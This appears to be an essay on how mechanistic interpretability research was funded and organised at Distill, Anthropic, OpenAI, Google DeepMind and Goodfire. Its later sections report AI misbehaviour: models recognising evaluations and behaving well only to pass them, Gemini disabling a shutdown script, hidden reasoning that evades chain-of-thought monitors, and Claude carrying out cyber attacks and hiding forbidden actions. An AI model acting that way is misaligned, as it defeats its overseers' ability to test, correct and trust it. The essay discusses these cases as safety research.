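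Olah said that the CLIP research would have been impossible without state-of-the-art models and close integration with the people building them. This only partly explains his move from OpenAI, where he already had both. He presumably doubted that the arrangement would continue, or wanted more say over it.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

As Olah moved between companies, he helped run Distill, a scientific journal that none of them owned. It launched formally in 2017, when he was still at Google, and published interactive articles about machine learning, with diagrams that readers could manipulate and code they could run in a browser. Most of the programme's main articles from its Google and OpenAI years appeared there, including the Circuits series.

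Distill's format suited the work because a researcher who claims that a neuron detects curves needs to show readers many pictures, and a conference paper of eight or nine pages has little space for them. Distill also gave collaborators from different companies somewhere neutral to publish. By August 2018, according to Distill (2018), the journal had published only 12 papers but attracted over a million readers. Its papers had an average of 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors admitted that the comparison favoured such a small journal.

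Distill's editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs. Few researchers could both do the science and design the diagrams, so the editors helped authors, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, the first 12 papers would have taken between 240 and 960 hours, or six weeks to six months of full-time work, not counting anything the editors turned down. They tried to fix this in 2018 by changing the review process and recruiting. These changes evidently weren't enough, because on 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite. Distill has not resumed as a regular journal.

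Olah, Nick Cammarata and two others drafted the announcement. Distill (2021) describes burnout among several volunteers and attributes it partly to conflicts inherent in the editor's role. An editor might spend 50 hours improving an article and then have to decide whether to reject it. If the editor's help amounted to co-authorship, accepting credit would create a conflict of interest. Because so few people wrote in this style, the editors were also among the people best suited to write for the journal, and critics accused them of using it to promote themselves. The editors responded by not publishing several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

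The editors had also stopped believing the theory behind the journal, which was that a formal journal would persuade universities and other employers to credit researchers for unusual work. After four years, they thought that liberal institutions judged good articles on their merits wherever they appeared, and that conservative institutions hadn't changed their position. They recommended that most authors self-publish.

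Distill may also have stopped because Olah was by then helping to build Anthropic, which had announced its first funding round five weeks earlier. Distill's announcement doesn't mention this, and the problems it describes were already visible in 2018, so the new job was probably at most a contributing factor.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers took the editors' advice and began publishing on their own website in December 2021. They called it the Transformer Circuits Thread, after the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared there in 2022, followed by the team's work on Claude. The articles are long and full of diagrams, like those in Distill, but people now produce them during paid working hours, and no editor has to choose between helping an author and judging the result.

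The website also solved a problem that had worried Distill's editors, who suspected that their high standards discouraged researchers from sharing early results. The team's informal *Circuits Updates* contain preliminary experiments and minor points that it never expects to turn into papers. The Anthropic bulletin for October 2026 contains one post, which describes a better way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The post incorporates an improvement published on an outside forum, and its writers have released their code. This way of publishing is fairly close to the open-notebook science that Olah wanted to do when he left Google.

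However, self-publication removes an independent check. Distill's editors doubted that conventional peer review caught many errors, and informal comments from colleagues may well be more useful. But an outside editor could reject an article by an OpenAI employee, while no outsider can reject one on Anthropic's website or tell which results the company has chosen to leave out. The editors had also warned that when an article appears on one organisation's site, readers may see it as that organisation's, which can put off potential collaborators.

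### How Anthropic raised money for it

Anthropic's first investors funded a company with no product. Olah told Wiblin in 2021 that it had 17 staff and no office, and would only do research for the near future. He described its "big bet on interpretability" as unusual. The company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, and he thought one good engineer could make the cluster at least 10% more reliable, which would be worth millions. Until it hired one, researchers had to maintain the cluster themselves.

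| Round | Amount | Led by | What Anthropic said about interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | It would develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust" |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | It had made progress in reverse engineering small language models, and wanted tools to check that safeguards worked |
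| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | Four investment firms, including Sequoia Capital | The money should advance safety and interpretability research, as well as pay for more computing |

Anthropic (2021) cited the team's earlier research on circuits and CLIP as part of its record when it announced its Series A, so work that Google and OpenAI had paid for helped a third company raise money. Tallinn, one of the investors, cared a lot about AI safety, according to Olah, and the others were mostly individuals rather than venture capital firms. Anthropic also registered as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can put a mission in its charter and give it priority over shareholders' returns. The round was legally an investment, but some of the people behind it seem to have had motives closer to a philanthropist's.

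Olah offered a commercial argument for interpretability. He thought AI models were becoming capable enough to be useful, and that customers would soon hesitate mainly because the models were unreliable and nobody understood how they worked. A company that solved those problems could sell the result, so interpretability had a place in the business plan, although a distant one.

SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) confirms that Bankman-Fried led the next round, on 29 April 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. Anthropic had about 40 staff by then. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. This could have been disastrous for a grantee relying on him for its next payment. But Anthropic had sold shares, which a bankrupt shareholder's creditors can sell to somebody else without the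 company having to cut its research.

As Anthropic began to sell products, it wrote more about them in its announcements. In its Series C announcement, it promoted a feature that let Claude read hundreds of pages at once, and welcomed a partner from the venture capital firm Spark Capital to its board. Anthropic (2026) still named interpretability as a use for its $65 billion round. But that round was more than 500 times as large as the Series A, and one phrase in an announcement gives little idea of how the company will divide the money.

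Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest explanation of why the company funded interpretability research. Anthropic worried that a sufficiently capable model might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. Better training methods could make this problem worse, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both pass. Anthropic thought telling them apart would be very difficult even with interpretability, and nearly impossible without it. It hoped eventually to inspect models the way programmers review code, and called the project "a big, risky bet".

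In the same document, Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability as one of six research directions and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

The team stayed small for longer than the company's fundraising might suggest. It had 17 positions in April 2024 and had hired ten people in 2023. If nobody left and it hired nobody in early 2024, it started 2023 with about seven people, almost two years after the Series A. There seems to be no comparable figure for 2025, when the team published its circuit-tracing papers. As a rough sign of the team's later importance, the company's research page lists 35 articles under interpretability and 50 under alignment, the largest category, although a two-paragraph post and a year's work may each count as one article.

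### What kept it going

There are several plausible explanations for the programme's survival, and they did not all apply at every company.

| | Google Brain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Olah and a few collaborators | Olah and a new team | Olah, some former colleagues and many new hires |
| Question | How do networks do what they do? | The same | The same |
| Need for the employer's own models | Slight | Essential for CLIP, slight for InceptionV1 | Slight for toy networks, essential for Claude |
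| Olah's position | Intern, then researcher | Team leader | Co-founder |

Olah and his question are the only constants across the three companies, but using them to explain why the programme lasted is partly circular. People call the work one programme because he kept asking the same question, so both were bound to be present throughout. If he had taken up another subject in 2018 and someone else had continued the work at Google, people would probably describe two programmes.

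Still, the stable question had some practical benefit, since it left room for the methods to change. Olah told Wiblin in 2021 that his team at OpenAI had been trying to understand neural networks fully, and in 2025 he told Time that he wanted a "holistic account" of the algorithms inside a model. Between those dates, his team moved from image models to language models, and from single neurons to features. A grant to study neurons in image models would have needed an amendment, or a programme officer willing to allow the change. Olah's employers apparently let him replace a method whenever he found a better one.

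The rest of the team was much less stable. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on both the Circuits series and Distill, is now at Goodfire. One of his ideas stayed at OpenAI, and William S recalls in *William S's Shortform* that he developed it there into a method for using language models to explain features. He then managed a team of four that studied features in context, and resigned in February 2024.

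OpenAI also continued interpretability research after he left. It later published *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which describes training models so that the circuits inside them are simpler, and it has advertised for a *Researcher, Interpretability* to join a dedicated team. A company can evidently continue interpretability research after losing the person who founded that work, but it may lose that person's particular line of research, since new staff will have their own ideas.

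Dario Amodei was also important. He and Olah were friends by 2012 or 2013, when Amodei was a graduate student, and they had adjacent desks at Google Brain, if Coconote's transcript of a conversation among Anthropic's founders is accurate. Amodei then became vice president of research at OpenAI, and he has run Anthropic since it began. He credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box. For most of the programme's life, a senior executive had known its leader for years and believed in his work. This may have protected the programme more than any formal commitment.

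Access to the employer's models explains less of the programme's survival than Olah's argument for founding Anthropic might suggest. The Clarity team did its most famous work on a model that Google had built years earlier, and a university group could have afforded the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Access became essential when the researchers wanted to show that their methods worked on a commercial model, as they did with Claude in 2024, about a decade into the programme.

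Olah's authority as a co-founder also came late; he had none as an intern. It probably helped between 2021 and 2023, when Anthropic was a young company with a few dozen staff and many other uses for good engineers. But there is no public record of anyone there trying to cut the team, so it is hard to know how much protection the team needed.

Company growth came later still, so it can't explain how the programme survived its first eight years, but it is the obvious explanation for the ten people hired in 2023. It has also made Olah rich. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts his fortune at just under $8 billion, presumably mostly on paper. That would cover nearly 80 years of global spending on mechanistic interpretability at $100 million a year, the top of Longterm Wiki's range.

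This is a single case, and people chose to study it because it survived, so it does not establish a method that other programmes can follow. Zeiler was interested in the same problem at around the same time and stopped, and there are presumably others whom nobody interviewed. Suppose a programme led by a company's founder has a 60% chance of lasting ten years if founders help, and a 30% chance if they make no difference. Seeing one such programme last favours the view that founders help by only two to one. A sceptic who began by thinking founders probably make no difference could reasonably still think so.

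The explanations are also hard to separate at Anthropic, where Olah gained a founder's authority, a friend as chief executive and closer access to large models all at once. Everyone in AI then benefited from an unusually large boom. If investors had turned Anthropic down in 2022, it would have had the same founders, staff and research question, but only its Series A to pay for a cluster costing tens of millions of dollars a year. The programme might then have ended at its third company, before anyone there had trained an autoencoder on Claude.

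## Why have company teams turned to shorter-term work?

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah described his team's research at Anthropic as a foundation for later work, with superposition as the problem to solve first. Three and a half years later, the team announced that it now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing to a long-term safety team, but it dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. All three companies still do interpretability research.

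### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company gave them four years and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Part of their plan was automated interpretability, in which AI systems would search a model's internals for signs of trouble.

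OpenAI's promise was unusually good for a long-term programme because it included both a number and a date. But it was less generous than it sounds, because it covered only a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company was buying more all the time. If its supply doubled every year, that fixed amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own figure. The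 evidence comes from Leike, who had just resigned, and from anonymous sources, but their accounts agree.

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after dissolving the team. A few weeks later, it released its large autoencoders with an accompanying paper, with Sutskever and Leike among the co-authors. Leo Gao, who led that work, was still doing ambitious interpretability at OpenAI in late 2025.

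OpenAI has since brought in outsiders as well, signing agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is Goodfire, which will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to examine models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Zvi approves of the assessors but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. If he is right, OpenAI has again given safety researchers less than it promised.

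### Amodei's deadline

In April 2025, eleven months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years.

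Amodei worried that this would be too late. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

These dates are hard to reconcile. The 2027 goal sounds nearly as demanding as the MRI, which he did not expect before 2030. He may have meant a rougher scan, or a target the team would probably miss. Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in a mid-sized model, and he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the team had found at most 3% of the concepts in its model. It had also found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected a model to contain.

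He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups, though he gave no figures. He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to allocate more resources to it. He also warned that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, and said competitors who disliked this should invest more too. He called for more academic researchers to work on interpretability, and for rules requiring companies to disclose how they use it to test models. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead over China, and that they could use part of that lead to give interpretability time to catch up.

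A team that took the essay's 2027 goal seriously had between 20 and 32 months left. That deadline was a strong reason to prefer work that produces results quickly, even though the essay is easy to read as a plea for patient funding.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team was less hopeful about full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that over the past year they had moved from pursuing complete reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability. Their priority was to help things go well with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

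Under their method, a researcher first chooses a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help with this. For example, she might want to stop future models from behaving differently in tests. She can't experiment on future models, so she looks for a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. She could take a model that behaves differently in tests and see whether she can suppress the difference. She starts with the simplest methods, such as rewording prompts or reading the model's written reasoning, and tries complicated ones only if those fail.

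The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A group led by Jack Lindsey found a simple way to interfere with this. They compared the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test with its activations on a prompt suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

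- direction: v = a(test) − a(real)
- adjusted activations: a′ = a − αv

Here a is the model's list of activations, v is what researchers call a steering vector, and α sets the strength of the change. With the adjustment, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The adjustment only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate may have been higher.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless in this case.

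In another case the team didn't need to look inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

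The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but advises them to start with something likely to matter, such as troubling behaviour in a real product, and to set a deadline in advance. The team itself aims for two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that would confirm her insight. If she can't find one, she may extend the deadline once, but should then move on. The team is wary of toy networks and tiny language models because their quirks may not carry over to large models.

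Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons for doubting that complete reverse-engineering was within reach:

- A feature may be spread across several layers, which makes superposition harder to untangle.
- Current models reason at length, use tools and take many turns, so the algorithm to explain is much more complicated than a single prediction.
- Autoencoders reconstruct activations with a significant error that "shows no signs of going away".
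- Other components may compensate for one that a researcher switches off, which the team calls self-repair.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the largest scale.

They described ambitious work as one bet among several and did not call for it to stop. They admitted that it might succeed with more time and investment, but claimed that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on safety problems in current models. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that AGI was only two to five years away. But they said they would still favour fast feedback if AGI were 20 years away.

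### Anthropic's 6 to 18 months

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically concentrated on fully understanding neural networks, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year.

Lindsey's first reason was that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works less well if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concluded that developers urgently need tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

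Lindsey's team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, and he said it had recently invested significantly in this work. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what influenced the model when it acted, and its activations may reveal this. The public also needs an explanation it can follow.

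The team still does some basic science, which Lindsey describes as research on model cognition and generalization. Generalization is how training on some situations affects a model's behaviour in others, and it matters because developers want to predict whether a change in training will make a model safer. The team also studies models at different levels of abstraction, for example by looking for a broad pattern in a model's thinking without first identifying every component involved. Recent work on Anthropic's interpretability page includes a study of a mental "workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output, and another of how emotion concepts function in the model.

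People on Anthropic's fellowship programme are also still working on basic methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons could be useful for safety without any extra training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The one new post in Anthropic's October bulletin also came from a fellowship project. These two examples are consistent with Anthropic leaving this kind of research to people on temporary placements, but they don't show that it does.

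Six to 18 months after the announcement is June 2027 to June 2028, which fits Amodei's 2027 goal quite well. A team trying to detect most problems by then would want better monitoring and more experience with real failures, and could postpone a complete account of how models work.

### How much was commercial pressure?

Companies rarely admit to cutting research to make money, so outsiders have to infer it. There is a great deal of circumstantial evidence at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. The list includes $500 billion of computing deals and an in-house chip team. Anthropic has also filed the prospectus for a public share offering. Public shareholders will see its results every quarter, and some will presumably question the value of long-term research. The prospectus probably won't show how much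 Anthropic spends on interpretability, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs but not each team's.

Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money. For example, the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. However, the decisions in Zvi's summary concern things like releases, safeguards, lobbying and customers. None protected a research programme that might take ten years, so the list is weak evidence of how patient the company would be with one.

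Some outsiders also suspect that Anthropic's leaders press the interpretability team for insights that would make models more capable. Judging by the public evidence, this is a guess about incentives.

There are two reasons to doubt that commercial pressure explains most of the change. DeepMind's team urged academics, who have no product to sell, to become more pragmatic too. And OpenAI, which faces at least as much pressure as its rivals, kept employing people to work on ambitious interpretability.

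Commercial and safety motives are also difficult to separate. Anthropic needed the Sonnet 4.5 steering work because its safety tests had stopped working just before a release. A company whose models have attacked other people's computers has to satisfy its customers and regulators as well as its safety researchers. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Better knowledge of what caused the incidents would have helped everyone involved.

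OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest example of commercial pressure. Chips used for safety experiments can't also serve customers or train the next product, and by Leike's account products were taking priority. But his team lost out on computing power for safety research in general, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI decided that interpretability in particular should produce results sooner.

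### How much was urgency?

Urgent safety needs explain Anthropic's change better than DeepMind's. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Incidents like this created work the team could hardly put off, and they happened in the year Lindsey says its priorities shifted. DeepMind's team had changed direction before then. Nanda and colleagues cited newly worrying behaviour, such as models' awareness of being tested, but mainly because it gave them something realistic to study.

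Hidden reasoning strengthens the case for urgency. DeepMind's shutdown investigation was quick because Gemini's written reasoning showed its confusion. If future models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will lose their easiest method and will need to examine activations more often.

This explains why a company would want interpretability now, but it doesn't show that short projects are the best response. Someone could accept Lindsey's points about monitoring and still conclude that Anthropic should spend more on fundamental methods, because the existing ones may not be good enough. Presumably the team thinks it can't wait for better methods.

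### Were the results disappointing?

DeepMind's team said it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Nanda spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and doesn't think he learned much in the first half of the year. An interview with Rob Wiblin presents him as thinking the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Olah has expressed doubts too, raising the possibility that "a large fraction of the neural network universe is effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional).

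*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, rejects the broader complaint that interpretability has not led to major innovations in AI. It cites work from 2013, in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of analysing an image model to find a better one. It also cites the more recent discovery of small copying mechanisms in language models, which helped other researchers design new kinds of model. These successes came from partial understanding, which DeepMind's team also considers valuable, so the essay is a better defence of interpretability in general than of its ambitious branch.

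It is harder to show that disappointment drove the change at Anthropic. Amodei was very optimistic in April 2025, when the team had just published its circuit-tracing papers. The announcement also came seven weeks after Nick Cammarata's essay in defence of neurons, which made probably the most encouraging claim about ambitious interpretability in years. Cammarata wrote that design improvements alone made 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none that were. But Anthropic's priorities had been changing for a year by then, and many interpretability researchers were not persuaded by the essay.

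### Does faster feedback produce better science?

DeepMind's team would probably say that the change improved its methods, whatever prompted it. In early 2024 the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be before an autoencoder was useful. When the team turned to proxy tasks, such as the comparison with ordinary probes, it learned fairly quickly what autoencoders were and weren't good for.

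Short deadlines are appealing because they let researchers try more ideas. A researcher who gives each idea two weeks can try about 25 a year, while one who gives each idea six months can try two. If one idea in 20 is good, and researchers can recognise a good idea within two weeks, the first researcher should find more than one a year and the second about one every ten years. But if good ideas take three months to show any promise, the first researcher will find none. The case for short deadlines therefore depends heavily on how early researchers can recognise a good idea.

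The evidence on this is mixed, and some of the best counterexamples come from DeepMind's own post. It reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result but not particularly for finding one. His steering work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project he supervised, a team led by Christina Lu spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character, and only then had a measurable task, testing whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to manipulate. Under a strict limit of two weeks with one two-week extension, they might have stopped before they found anything.

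Nanda and colleagues accept that such freedom is reasonable for Lindsey's team, which has good judgement and is often among the first to examine a new model. They don't expect most researchers to have these advantages. This is plausible, but it makes their rule seem more like sensible advice for ordinary circumstances than a general law of good research. The rule fits Cammarata's work even less well, because he spent months on neurons, partly in an old image model of the kind Nanda's team is wary of.

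DeepMind's team turned to shorter-term work mostly because of disappointing results and a belief in faster feedback. Its members gave these reasons themselves, and they changed their work soon after their own negative results. Urgent needs best explain Anthropic's shift, and commercial interests probably reinforced them.

### The case for staying ambitious

Gao replied within about a week of DeepMind's announcement, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave his own opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team. The exchange was friendly, and both Nanda and Lindsey commented on his drafts.

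He gave two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming against its developers, and a detailed account of its internals could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. He compared this to finding a bug with a proper debugger, which lets a programmer see many wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing a few values at a time. Second, future AI will probably be very different from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

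Gao also disputed the claim that ambitious work lacks good feedback. One test starts, as OpenAI's 2023 study did, by predicting activations from written explanations. The researcher then replaces the real activations with the predictions and measures how much worse the model performs. If it performs as well as before, the explanations have captured what matters. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind that researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though a sceptic might reasonably conclude that the goal is too far away.

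There has been clear progress on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the explanation still left out much of the model. Gao's group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, around 250 times fewer. However, they did this by training new models to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models, and he hopes first for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

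One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain about any one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for explanations that are only better than those of pragmatic researchers, it is unclear why he should call the work ambitious. But the same reader wanted most of this research to continue because it might produce new tools and apply better to future models.

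Another reader argued that pragmatic methods have a limit. Suppose a developer has a detector for deception and trains a model until the detector stops finding any. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Ambitious interpretability might reveal the cause of the deception, which the developer could then correct directly. The reader thought people should call a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

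DeepMind's team also wants its work to be useful in roughly ten years, so their disagreement is more about whether a worthwhile ten-year project should produce something useful along the way than about patience. DeepMind's team thinks it usually should, and that ambitious researchers should have to show results on practical tasks like everyone else.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this standard. Looking inside a model takes more work than using simpler methods that rely only on its outputs. If funders and managers judge both by the same measurements, the interpretability research that continues will be whatever scored well, even if it explained little. The critique's example is the natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic method that turns a model's activations into readable text. The text may include thoughts that the model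 never had, and a researcher can't trace which part of the activations produced it.

This is a real risk, but researchers could also spend years on explanations nobody can use. It seems sensible for the field to do both kinds of work, as DeepMind's team and Gao each more or less recommend, but nobody is responsible for the balance. Nanda and colleagues were advising the next researcher, at a time when they thought too many people were already doing ambitious work. Their advice becomes less persuasive as more people follow it, and by December 2026 Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction.

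## Can interpretability support itself as a business?

Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, has raised $207 million since 2024 by arguing that companies will pay to understand and repair their AI models. It doesn't seem to have published any revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the research its customers pay for. Investors probably pay for most of it, and they hope for a large return.

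### Goodfire's three rounds

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruitment start-up, and McGrath had founded Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. About two months later, Goodfire announced its first funding, to build tools for developers to inspect and edit their models.

| Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors include | What Goodfire promoted |
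|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures | Tools for debugging and editing models |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Wing | Ember, a platform giving users direct access to a model's internals |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital | Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt | A "model design environment", and scientific discoveries |

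Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* includes an endorsement from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, 2% of the round, so Amodei's public support was probably worth more to Goodfire than the money. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

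Goodfire, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so it can pay for basic research that may never make money. But this legal form doesn't require the company's directors to fund any particular research, and shareholders still elect them.

### How venture funding works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and other investors, and uses it to buy newly issued shares in start-ups. It receives no interest and usually can't ask for its money back. It makes a profit only if someone later buys the shares for more, normally when a larger company acquires the start-up or when it lists on a stock exchange.

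Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what the Series B investors paid for their stake. If the valuation includes the new money, as is usual in such announcements, they bought 12% of the company. To triple their money, they would need a sale or listing at $3.75 billion, or more if Goodfire issued new shares in the meantime and diluted their stake.

To triple its money, a fund needs much larger returns from its successful start-ups, because most start-ups fail and the successful ones have to cover the losses. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Ten fail completely and seven just return the money. For the fund to triple its $20 million, the remaining three have to return $53 million between them, or on average nearly 18 times what the fund paid for each.

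A modest success isn't much use to such a fund. A company that earned enough to employ 50 interpretability researchers indefinitely would be a great help to a field this small, but its investors would probably be disappointed and might press it to grow faster or find a buyer.

The money also arrives in instalments. Before each round, the company needs evidence of progress that will convince people who are mostly not interpretability researchers. How long it has to produce that evidence depends on its runway, meaning how long its cash will last. Goodfire publishes neither its costs nor its headcount, so assume it employs 100 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and spends $20 million a year on computing:

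- annual cost: 100 × $400,000 + $20 million = $60 million
- runway: $150 million ÷ $60 million a year = 2.5 years

Without revenue or cash left from earlier rounds, the Series B would last until August 2028. If raising the next round takes six months, investors will judge the company on what it has achieved by February 2028, after two years' work. Start-ups tend to hire as soon as they have money, and if Goodfire doubled its spending after the first year, the cash would run out in November 2027. At the original level of spending, revenue of $15 million a year would make the money last three years and four months.

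Two years is a short time in this field, where researchers have argued about superposition for more than four. A company that staked its next funding round on settling that argument would have taken a large risk. It is much safer to show investors something a non-specialist can appreciate, such as a satisfied customer or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Goodfire hasn't yet had to rely on its investors' patience. It raised its second round eight months after the first and its third ten months after that, during a boom in AI investment. Investors may be less patient with slow research if the boom ends.

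### What it sells, and to whom

In 2024, Goodfire first pitched tools for changing a model's behaviour by editing its internals. Its next product was Ember, and its current one is a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. Silico has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, and customers have to request access.

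In May 2026 Goodfire announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of a company's security controls. Large businesses often require this before they give a supplier access to their data, so Goodfire was evidently serious about selling to them.

The simplest commercial argument for interpretability is that it can save companies money. A business that wants to check a chatbot's replies can pay for a second language model to read each one. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that the first model has already computed. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* claims that one of its methods cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge. The Japanese internet company Rakuten seems to be this kind of customer. A conference talk listed in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* uses Rakuten's detection of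 personal data in several languages to compare working directly on a model's internals with expensive judging.

Cheap probes are a difficult basis for a billion-dollar company, because anyone with labelled examples and access to a model's activations can train one. Goodfire presumably has to make money from harder problems, or from customers who would rather not hire their own interpretability researchers.

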